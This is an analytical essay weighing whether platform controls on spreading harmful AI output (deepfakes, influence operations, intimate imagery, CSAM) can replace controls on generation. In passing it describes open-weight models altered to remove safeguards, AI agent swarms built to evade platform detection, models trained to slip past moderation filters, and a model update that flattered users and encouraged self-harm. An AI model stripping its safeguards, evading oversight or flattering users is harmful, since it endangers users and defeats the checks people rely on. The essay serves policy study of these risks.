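# Can Controlling the Distribution of Harmful AI Outputs Substitute for Controlling Their Generation?

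## What are the two kinds of control, and where does each act?

Some of the text, images, sound and video that generative AI models produce is harmful, such as a faked statement by a politician, a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it, or a letter written to defraud. People can limit the harm at two points. A *generation control* limits what a model can or will produce, through methods such as filtered training data, refusals, output filters and restricted access. A *distribution control* limits how far finished output travels, for instance by capping how often people can forward a message or by deleting a post.

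Some researchers and developers argue that distribution controls are enough. They say that harm arises when output spreads and that platforms can limit this spread, so nobody needs to restrict what models produce. A *platform* here is a social network, messaging app or video site where people see content made by others. If this argument is right, a company could publish a powerful model with no safeguards and leave Facebook and WhatsApp to deal with the consequences.

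### The chain from model to harm

A developer trains a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, against a large body of examples, and then releases it. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights secret, and customers send their requests to machines that the developer controls. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can run and alter the model on their own hardware. People upload altered versions to model hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Somebody then uses a model, or an app built on one, to make an item and posts it on a platform. Other people see it, some share it, and some believe it and act on it.

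*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes almost the same chain for sexual deepfake videos and places the bottlenecks near the top, at the developers and the hosting sites. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) uses a coarser scheme with four places to intervene: model construction, model access, content dissemination, and belief formation. Generation controls act on construction and access, and distribution controls act on dissemination. Measures aimed at belief, such as published corrections, fall into neither category.

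For example, in October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, appeared on Facebook. An AI version of a real newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, had withdrawn. An AI Connolly confirmed it, and an AI correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival would automatically become president. According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the clip stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares.

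The Irish Times did not identify the model behind the clip, so suppose first that it was closed. Its operator could have intervened at several points. Kamachee and colleagues list the controls OpenAI reported using on DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched as a closed model in April 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual material out of the training data, blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the finished images, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. A similar name filter covering candidates and newsreaders might have blocked the prompt for the Connolly clip. If it didn't, an operator watching the logs might have noticed one customer making several fake bulletins about the same election, since the Facebook account behind the clip carried several.

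Political fabrication is hard for a filter to detect because the prompts are often unremarkable and the offence lies in presenting the result as true, as Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Solender (2026) reports in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm campaign up to October 11, with $137 million behind them. One showed a Michigan Senate candidate at a board game with a "Death to America" card, and it carried written and spoken notices about the use of AI. Ads in Georgia that showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments carried no notice. Whether a campaign will add a notice can't be determined from a request to generate either scene. State rules mostly apply after generation, with 27 states requiring some form of disclosure and four prohibiting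 certain uses outright. No federal law deals specifically with such ads.

Once the Connolly clip was on Facebook, control over it passed to Meta, Facebook's owner. A platform can delete an item, label it, or demote it (rank it lower in people's feeds). It can also act on sharing. A *forwarding limit* caps how many chats a user can pass a message to at once. A *friction prompt* makes a user pause before sharing, and a *virality circuit breaker* slows a fast-growing item or topic without deleting it. The clip's 30,000 views and 200 shares come to 150 views per share, so either a few shares reached large audiences or many viewers met the clip by some other route, such as Facebook's own recommendations, which a friction prompt doesn't affect.

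Outsiders can only ask platforms to remove content. O'Brien and Culloty (2026), in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, describe the reporting channel that operated during this election. Their organisation, the disinformation monitor EDMO Ireland, flagged 177 posts and accounts to Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn. The companies had no duty to act on any of them, and acted on half. X took no part in the scheme, although the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported tens of thousands of views on X as well as on Facebook. RTÉ reported fake bulletins on YouTube too. Even Ireland's media regulator does not see requesting removal as its job. Its chairperson told a parliamentary committee that its role was to judge whether platforms had acted properly. RTÉ reported that, at the same hearing, the Electoral Commission said it was satisfied that it had caught the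 clip "within minutes". If both that and the 12 hours are correct, most of the delay came after the Commission had noticed the clip.

The 30,000 views measure *exposure*, the total number of times people see harmful items. *Reach*, the number of different people who see at least one, will be lower if some people watched twice. Neither measures harm, which occurred only if somebody who meant to vote for Connolly believed the bulletin and stayed at home on Friday.

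### What changes when the weights are public

Now suppose the person who made the clip ran an open-weight model on their own computer, so no company saw the prompt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, names three controls that fail for this reason: identity checks on users, restrictions on what goes into and comes out of the model, and oversight of where it runs. All three work only if the user reaches the model through the developer. A developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run it.

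A model learns to refuse requests during training, so its refusals are stored in the weights and still deter people who use the released model unmodified. But people who have the weights can remove the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are thousands of open-weight text models modified specifically to disable safeguards. Someone with no technical skill can download one.

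A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI reverted to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped offering it, every existing copy would still work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

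Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one generation control that continues to work after release, because the model never learned the material and every copy starts without that knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that this can be ten times as effective against later harmful retraining as defences added after training. However, Tse and colleagues note that a user can supply the missing information when using the model. Results also vary by subject. Evidence collected by Casper and colleagues suggests that filtering out whole fields of science creates a lasting barrier, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. Their evidence also includes an ineffective attempt on gpt-oss.

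The control that best survives open release is almost useless against fake bulletins like the Connolly clip, though it may do a good deal against other harms. A fake bulletin consists of faces, a studio, a crowd and people talking. Any useful video model has to learn these things, so there is no hazardous body of knowledge to leave out of its training.

Open release also makes it harder for platforms to control distribution. A company that runs a closed model can put a watermark, a hidden signal that marks an item as synthetic, into everything the model makes. A platform that looks for the signal can then label or demote the item. Tse and colleagues observe that people who run open weights themselves can leave out such watermarks, which makes synthetic material harder for platforms to tell from authentic footage. Giving up some generation controls therefore makes certain distribution controls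 less effective.

| Link in the chain | Control | Who operates it | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Filtering the training data | Developer | Lasts |
| Training | Teaching the model to refuse | Developer | Present at first; altered copies may lack it |
| Use of the model | Filters on prompts and output | Whoever runs the model | Optional for the user |
| Use of the model | Identity checks, monitoring, account bans | Whoever runs the model | Gone when users run it themselves |
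| Hosting of model files | Removing harmful altered models | Hosting site | Possible, but existing copies remain |
| Posting and sharing | Removal, labels, demotion, forwarding limits, friction prompts, circuit breakers | Platform | Still available; labels lose reliability |

Open and closed are the ends of a range. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places hosted access and programming interfaces between a system that never leaves the company and one whose weights, data and code are all public. A developer can also open a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Once a model is open, however, the developer can't close it again.

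### Two things that go by the name "distribution"

Researchers use "distribution" for the circulation of both outputs and models. Kamachee and colleagues call Hugging Face and Civitai "distribution platforms" and add a footnote to distinguish them from the social media sites where the images end up. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map 11 kinds of technology behind synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. Their map separates "developer platforms", which host models, from "distribution channels", which carry pictures.

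The two kinds of control need separate evidence. When a hosting site deletes a model built to undress people in photographs, it restricts access to a tool, so fewer people can make the images. That is a generation control, even though the site's business is distributing files. Facebook's deletion of the Connolly clip is a distribution control and does not affect the tool that made the clip. Success by the hosting site would not show that Facebook can contain what the tool produces.

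Generation and distribution controls differ in what they limit, regardless of who runs them. In late December 2025, users of X asked Grok, a chatbot made by the related company xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results directly in the comments. X then restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, which is a generation control imposed by a platform. The restriction was incomplete because free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app, according to Ding and colleagues. Laws also differ in which stage they target. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove reported NCII within 48 hours but does not regulate the models, while a 2025 Arkansas statute lets the state sue the provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards.

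### The claim under test

Write H(G, D) for the harm that results when developers and hosting sites apply generation controls G and platforms apply distribution controls D, with 0 for no controls of that kind. The strong claim is that platforms could run some set of controls D′ for which

H(0, D′) ≤ H(G, D).

The claim is that if generation were unrestricted, platform controls alone would keep harm no higher than it would be with generation controls in place. D stands for what platforms already do, so the claim allows them to improve, but without any help from generation controls.

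A much weaker claim is that distribution controls are useful, or H(G, D) < H(G, 0). Hardly anyone disputes it, and it is easy to slide from it to the strong claim. Suppose generation controls hold the number of fake candidate videos at 100, and each gets 10,000 views, for a million in all. Without those controls, the number of videos rises to 1,000 and total views rise to ten million. A new platform measure that halves every video's audience would help by cutting the total to five million, but that is still five times the exposure with generation controls in place.

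The strong claim doesn't follow from the weakness of generation controls either. Rescorla thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and wants policy to focus on downstream effects. But Rescorla also thinks it is difficult to stop malicious output from spreading, partly because nobody can reliably detect much of it. Someone who accepts both points has no particular reason to think that either kind of control can substitute for the other.

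The strong claim requires platforms only to hold the harm to the level that realistic generation controls would leave, not to eliminate it. Capable open-weight models are already in circulation, and *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* notes that propagandists can succeed without AI at all, so H(G, D) is well above zero.

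## Why do some researchers say that distribution is the bottleneck?

Propagandists managed without AI for a long time, and some researchers infer that AI doesn't change much for them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* in June 2023, and others have built on it since. They accept that generative AI makes false text, images and video much cheaper to produce. But getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and they say AI doesn't lower the cost of distribution. They summarize their argument in AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* by saying that AI reduces bad actors' costs but gives them no new capabilities.

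### Cheap to make, expensive to spread

Their main example is a hoax on Twitter, now X, in which somebody posted an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon denied the story. The hoax still caused a brief panic and moved the stock market.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the hoaxer could have used Photoshop or an old photograph of a bombing. A digital artist could have made a more convincing image in ten minutes. The hoaxer needed a blue check mark, which made the account look like a news organisation, and retweets from several verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. Twitter had made check marks cheap and easy to get. So they blame the platform, and by their reasoning a stricter image generator would have made little difference.

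A little arithmetic makes the claim more precise. Suppose a fake costs c to make and d to put in front of an audience. A budget B then pays for B/(c + d) fakes with audiences. If AI makes generation free, the same budget pays for B/d, so the number grows by a factor of

(c + d)/d = 1 + c/d.

If an item costs $50 to generate (c) and $950 to distribute (d), making generation free lets the same budget cover about 5% more items. If the two costs were swapped, it would cover 20 times as many. Kapoor and Narayanan in effect claim that c/d is small for disinformation. They don't claim this for sexual deepfakes or voice-cloning scams, which can do harm without a wide audience.

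Paid political advertising fits the claim well. Sponsors spent an average of more than $600,000 on each of the AI-generated ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted in the 2026 midterms. Presumably most of that money bought airtime and placement, and image generators don't make airtime cheaper.

Unpaid posts fit less well. The fake Connolly bulletin probably got its 30,000 views at very little cost to whoever posted it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves observe that on a service like TikTok, where an algorithm picks what people see, what a video contains matters, not who made it. Some synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views in 2023. On a feed like that, d is close to zero. Most posts reach few people and a few reach a huge audience, so somebody who can make a thousand clips for the price of one gets a thousand chances at a huge audience instead of one.

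### Limited demand and limited attention

The argument therefore holds only if free distribution wouldn't lead people to consume many more falsehoods. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. More supply would matter only if falsehoods were scarce or if people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find. Neither seems true, since misinformation is abundant, it rarely sits behind a paywall, and much of it goes unnoticed.

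These researchers' evidence is about who consumes misinformation. The average internet user sees very little of it, while a small group of very active users sees a lot. Members of that group differ from other people in having, for example, less trust in institutions or stronger party loyalties, but they don't have better access to misinformation. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find in different countries, yet they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

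Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubt that better fakes would change much, because most people get nearly all their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see them. Reliable content is so much more common that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before misinformation outweighed it. They also note that attention is limited, so only so many items can go viral.

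The last point proves less than it might seem to, because finite attention limits how much people look at, but not what share of it is harmful. A new fake might displace an older fake or a football clip. The argument therefore depends mostly on demand, and the evidence about demand is best for partisan rumour, which people seek out because it suits them. The Connolly clip, by contrast, imitated RTÉ, the kind of mainstream source most people rely on, and met an ordinary wish for election news. Someone with no appetite for misinformation could still watch a clip of a familiar newsreader announcing that a candidate has withdrawn.

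Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

If they are right about demand, removing generation controls would add little harm from disinformation. In the strong claim's notation, H(0, D) would be only slightly above H(G, D), leaving platforms a small gap to close. But the gap would be small mostly because audiences are hard to win and don't want much more disinformation, so its size would provide very little evidence about whether forwarding limits or deletions work.

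### What a model doesn't know about its user

The bottleneck argument implies that generation controls on disinformation are mostly unnecessary. In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan added a separate argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that these controls mostly can't work because whether an output is harmful depends on context the model doesn't have.

These researchers use phishing as their example. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is near and that they need to open an attachment. The text looks like an ordinary email. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked page, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model. To refuse to write phishing emails, the model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

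The same is true of disinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media did 50 times as much as false information to increase vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could ask even an honest model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading framing afterwards.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against giving the model more context, because it would need extensive access to a user's personal information to judge that user's intent. Such access would break a basic rule of computer security, that each component should have only the access it needs, and create a new way for personal data to leak.

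Some researchers conclude that the main defences against harmful AI output belong where attackers use it. Against phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings about malicious sites, operating system protections and staff training. Engineers have spent decades improving the technical defences against human attackers, and a filter can check the sender and the link as well as the wording. Only some of these defences control distribution. An email filter stops a message from arriving, but a browser warning acts after the recipient has clicked. Facebook has no equivalent of the browser warning for a fake news bulletin, because by the time someone has watched the clip, it has already had its effect.

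Kapoor and Narayanan allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CSAM is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so no context could make a request for it acceptable, and they think it is important to train models to refuse such requests.

They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as another exception, but corrected this after a reader objected. NCII is an excellent example of their rule because a model can't determine whether the person in a picture consented, so it can only refuse NCII by refusing all intimate imagery. They add that many developers accept this tradeoff and that it is worth making, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

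This correction is important, despite appearing in a footnote, because it means that developers can still restrict what a model generates when the model lacks the context to tell harmful uses from legitimate ones. The restriction will block some legitimate uses too, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many. The loss would be enormous for emails, but for nude images of people it is small enough that companies accept it. Videos of politicians and newsreaders are somewhere in between, since a ban on real candidates' faces would also stop satire and campaigns' own ads, which some people value and others don't.

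One generation control avoids the problem of context. A company that runs a closed model can review an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, and compare it with a campaign that has since appeared in public. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and they call it a notable potential advantage of closed models. In 2024 they also said that nobody outside the companies had reliable evidence of how well it worked.

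### Evidence from elections and influence operations

The 2024 elections were an early test, and the predicted wave of AI fakes had little effect. In *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, written after most of that year's 65 or more national elections, Motyl and Gurley judged that many of the media moments with the most impact were real events, such as the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's poor debate performance. They compare making a deepfake to carving a misleading map on the wall of a deserted cave, where it harms nobody until the carver finds a way to show it to people.

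Government Technology's report on a 2024 Brookings Institution event described findings from Community Notes, the programme through which X users add context to misleading posts. The findings suggested that there was no "overwhelming flood" of generated content, and that real images and videos taken out of context remained a problem.

This is fairly weak evidence. Motyl and Gurley judge which events mattered but don't measure it. Community Notes cover only the posts that volunteers annotate, and a low count of AI fakes wouldn't show how far each one spread compared with an ordinary falsehood. A proper test would compare the audiences of AI-made and other falsehoods on the same topic.

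Alarmist talk about AI could also reduce trust in democracy, according to *Don't Panic Yet*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's review of the evidence on generative AI and elections. Trump needed no AI and very little effort to claim falsely in August 2024 that AI had inflated the crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies.

More detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, after the company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI rated the campaigns 5 and 4 on a six-point severity scale. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, these were the first campaigns OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

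The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which recruited people in Latin America. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the recruits apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by the recruits. But the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

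But the operators of the Russian campaign mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators had reason to exaggerate their success to their superior, so the official denials are better evidence of the campaign's reach than their reports.

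The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies.

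This is about as close to a natural comparison as the subject offers, because the same people used the same model for both jobs. The mass-produced comments had no audience and did not spread, while the articles reached audiences that real publications had already built. The articles also did not depend on volume. A hundred pieces over 15 months is about one a month for each invented journalist, and people could easily have written that many without the model. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

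However, the case is less clear-cut because the Iranian operators also used ChatGPT to prepare their pitches to editors, which is distribution work. If AI makes it easier to write a plausible pitch in fluent English, then it lowers d as well as c, contrary to what Kapoor and Narayanan said. A platform's forwarding limit or circuit breaker would also have come too late, since editors had already decided to publish.

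OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models. An operator who wanted thousands of fakes would have good reason to make them with an open-weight model, because no company could watch. Other campaigns that OpenAI stopped in 2026 did use its models to make content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, describes accounts that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes Russian accounts that used AI-written posts and a fake index of national "sovereignty".

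Some of the best evidence that generation isn't the bottleneck exists because OpenAI kept control of generation. It learned what the operators were doing by monitoring their accounts, and it responded by banning them. A developer that releases a model openly gives up both of these controls.

### Is safety sometimes a property of the model?

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replied to the essay about context. O'Keefe thinks the essay makes a number of important points and some incorrect ones. Some interventions make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the wider system or the setting where people use it. Working out which is which takes skill, and O'Keefe finds blanket statements that exclude either level unhelpful.

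*Position* (2026) makes a similar argument, that developers should treat control over a model's capabilities as a separate goal from alignment. It groups these controls by whether they act on training data, alter the model's weights or internal representations, or surround the finished system. Each kind tends to fail in a different way when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they aren't against training models to refuse. They credit it with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making casual misuse harder, but they deny that it can be the *primary* defence. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about who does the harm. Refusals won't stop a state-backed team with a budget and a supply of fake identities, but they may well stop someone who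 acts on a whim and gives up at the first obstacle. Influence operations come mostly from well-funded, state-backed teams, which is one reason the bottleneck argument looks strongest there.

### Persuasion tailored to one person

One commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 summary post objected that generative AI can tailor disinformation to each individual and keep talking with them, which the commenter called a step change rather than a mere saving. The commenter gave the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that crudely targeted groups of voters in 2016.

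Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a tailored message still has to reach its audience, and that better ad text doesn't improve the systems that choose who sees which ad. Studies of targeted political advertising find small effects that depend heavily on context, partly because many people ignore the messages.

The evidence on persuasion has shifted somewhat since then. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which language models changed deeply held beliefs. Field experiments on online influence still find modest shifts in attitude, if any. These results are compatible because participants in a laboratory experiment have agreed to read what the experimenter provides. Such experiments measure how persuasive a message is once someone pays attention to it, whereas the bottleneck argument is about getting that attention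 in the first place.

A chatbot that befriends people could get both. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. But in a 2024 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan named the ability to sustain a persuasive political conversation over a long period as a key capability to watch for, and suggested that researchers build a bot that can do this to prepare defences.

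### Accounts that supply their own distribution

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a larger version of that bot. By a swarm they mean a group of AI agents that run social media accounts, each with its own persona, and that coordinate with one another. An older network of automated accounts repeats one script, which makes it easy to spot. A swarm would work differently:

- The agents map who follows whom and find communities that might be receptive.
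- They join those communities, pick up the local slang and post things that members like, so that real people start to follow them.
- They try out many versions of a message, measure the response and spread the versions that do best.
- They stay for months, posting at irregular times like ordinary users.

One operator could run thousands of such personas, which would look to an outsider like independent people who happen to agree. Schroeder and colleagues expect this false consensus to be the most immediate effect, because people adjust their opinions to what they think others believe.

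If swarms work as described, they weaken the bottleneck argument. In the arithmetic above, cheap generation makes little difference as long as d stays high. A swarm would lower d because its operator could grow an audience with the same technology that writes the posts, instead of having to buy or borrow one.

Both sides point to the same history. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large covert operation on Twitter. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and they found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan cite findings of this kind to show that people overrate influence operations. Schroeder and colleagues think that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited the operation, and that language models remove those limits.

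Who is right depends on why so few people saw so much of the agency's content. If the agency lacked the staff to enter more communities, a swarm could reach the other 99%. If the 1% were the people who wanted that kind of content, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect, a swarm would mostly supply them with more of it. The concentration figure alone is consistent with both explanations.

The swarm is also still largely a forecast, though Schroeder and colleagues call it imminent. The Iranian comments are slight evidence against it, since hardly anyone noticed them, but batches of generated comments are very different from thousands of accounts that learn from feedback. A swarm's own likes and follows don't count as exposure, because real people have to see the posts, and that still depends on what the platform shows them.

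For this reason, the proposed remedies are largely aimed at platforms. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* recommends looking for agreement too uniform to be a coincidence and reducing the rewards for fake engagement. But current methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, and a swarm could deliberately vary its behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues also want controls on the models, including standard tests of how persuasive a model is. They don't treat either kind of control as sufficient.

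Smaller platforms may be more vulnerable than large ones. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* agrees that getting content in front of people is often the hard part, but warns that someone could train a language model specifically to write text that gets past moderation filters. This would most affect platforms that judge posts mainly by their wording. Platforms that also check IP addresses, account histories and user behaviour can use evidence that better prose doesn't hide. For this reason, according to the article, Meta will probably cope, while services like Bluesky are a greater concern.

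### What if neither kind of control works?

Rescorla doubts that controlling either generation or distribution will work, and is much less hopeful than Kapoor and Narayanan about defences that act after generation. The best detectors of AI-generated content have extremely high error rates. Better detectors may not help for long, because an attacker can test each fake against the detector and post only the ones that pass. Watermarks don't solve the problem either, since people have already built tools to remove them.

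Rescorla prefers to label what is genuine. Under the standards of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each picture, and editing software adds its own signature with each change. Publishers could also sign what they release. If RTÉ signed its bulletins, for example, viewers could be suspicious of a supposed RTÉ bulletin without a signature.

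Kapoor and Narayanan dismissed this approach in 2023, arguing that bad actors would ignore a voluntary standard. This is a good objection to labels on fakes, but a weaker one to labels on authentic footage, because viewers are supposed to notice when a forger hasn't signed. Their other objection is harder to answer. They cite a study in which people disbelieved honest media because it carried no provenance information. This will keep happening as long as most genuine footage is unsigned, and Rescorla reports that it is. iPhones don't add C2PA labels, among Google's phones only the Pixel 10 does, and messaging apps and social media sites often alter files in ways that break the signature. Even a universal system would only help people decide whether to believe what they had seen, without reducing their exposure to it.

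Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They now argue for "resilience", meaning many defences spread across society, rather than a single point of control at the AI companies. They say open-weight models are only a few months behind the best models, so restricting access to the best ones gains a few months at most.

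They admit that their own proposal, resilience, requires money and cooperation from far more people than a rule for a few AI companies does, and they call the US government's record on it so far "underwhelming". Platforms' defenses have weakened in some respects. Motyl and Gurley, who also think that distribution is the real problem, note that social media companies employed thousands of experts to protect the 2020 US election and then laid many of them off before 2024. The strong claim is about what platforms *could* do, but a developer who releases a model because of that claim is relying on platforms to actually do it.

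## Which harms depend on wide circulation, and which do not?

Kapoor and Narayanan's bottleneck argument doesn't cover sexual deepfakes or voice-cloning scams. So it helps to know how much of the harm comes from spread before asking how well platforms can limit it.

A simple test is to imagine that almost nobody sees an item, and to ask how much harm is left. Write the harm from one item as

h = f + kx,

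where x is the number of times other people see the item and k is the harm that each view adds. The fixed part, f, is the harm that occurs even if nobody sees the item except its maker and, where there is one, its intended victim. Forwarding limits, demotion and deletion all work by lowering x. With one exception, which concerns messages to a single victim, they leave f alone.

This puts a ceiling on what platforms can achieve. Suppose generation controls hold the number of harmful items at N₁, and without those controls the number would be N₀. If platforms did a perfect job and x fell to zero, the harm without generation controls would still be N₀f. With generation controls and ordinary platforms, it is N₁(f + kx). The strong claim can therefore hold only if

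N₀/N₁ ≤ 1 + kx/f.

If an item's audience adds as much harm as the item does unseen, the right-hand side is 2, and the claim fails once the number of items more than doubles, however well the platforms' controls work. If the audience adds only a tenth as much, the claim fails once the number of items grows by more than 10%. When f is zero, there is no such limit, and whether the claim holds depends on how well the controls work.

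Each additional person who sees an output doesn't add the same amount of harm. A fake nude harms the victim more when a classmate sees it than when a stranger does, and a rumour may have no effect until it reaches thousands of people. But kinds of output differ so much in f that even this crude formula sorts them fairly well.

| Kind of output | Harm when almost nobody sees it | What more viewers add |
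|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Large if it depicts a real child; disputed if it doesn't | Further harm to the child, sometimes for decades |
| Fraud, sextortion and harassment aimed at one person | Nearly all of it | Little, though public ads find more victims |
| Intimate images of someone the maker knows | Some, mostly as fear and violation | A lot from the first few dozen viewers, then less |
| Malicious code and weapons knowledge | Nearly all of it | More users, if someone posts it |
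| Floods of reports or messages | Depends on the number of items | Almost nothing |
| Political and financial rumours | Almost none | Nearly all of it |

### Material that is harmful once someone has made it

Synthetic CSAM often has a real victim. Offenders draw on real children's faces and bodies, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and gets it removed. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the national channel for reporting child sexual exploitation. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Other offenders feed old abuse images into a generator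 to make new ones of the same child.

An image of an entirely invented child is a harder case. The IWF argues that viewing such material can increase the risk that the viewer goes on to abuse a child in person. Some related evidence comes from Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own behaviour. Its head says in the IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) that 91% of callers who had accessed AI-made images had also seen images of real children. This shows that the two habits go together among these callers, but not which came first or whether the synthetic images made anything worse.

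Circulating abusive images causes harm beyond that of making them. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes one child whose images have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to the centre. Deleting such images is worthwhile, but it can't undo the harm caused by making them.

The figures on scale look dramatic, but most of them need explaining. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It put 65% of them in the gravest category in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. A later IWF count gives 3,443 videos and a total of 8,029 criminal AI-made images and videos. These came from 491 reports, up from 193 the year before. According to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), the IWF assessed 6,310 images in those six months, 40% more than the roughly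 4,500 it found in all of 2025.

These are counts of what analysts found. One report can contain many files, and the IWF acknowledges that the video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public sends in. It also notes that several open-source video models came out in 2025, which may explain some of the rise. AI-made material remains a small part of the IWF's work. Of the 312,030 reports of abuse material of all kinds that it confirmed in 2025, 491 included realistic AI imagery.

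NCMEC's numbers are easier to misread because a report linked to generative AI does not necessarily involve a synthetic image. The CyberTipline received 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but this more than 300-fold increase does not measure the growth in synthetic images. NCMEC breaks down the 2025 figure as follows.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
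| Submissions from Amazon AI Services with no information anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
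| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
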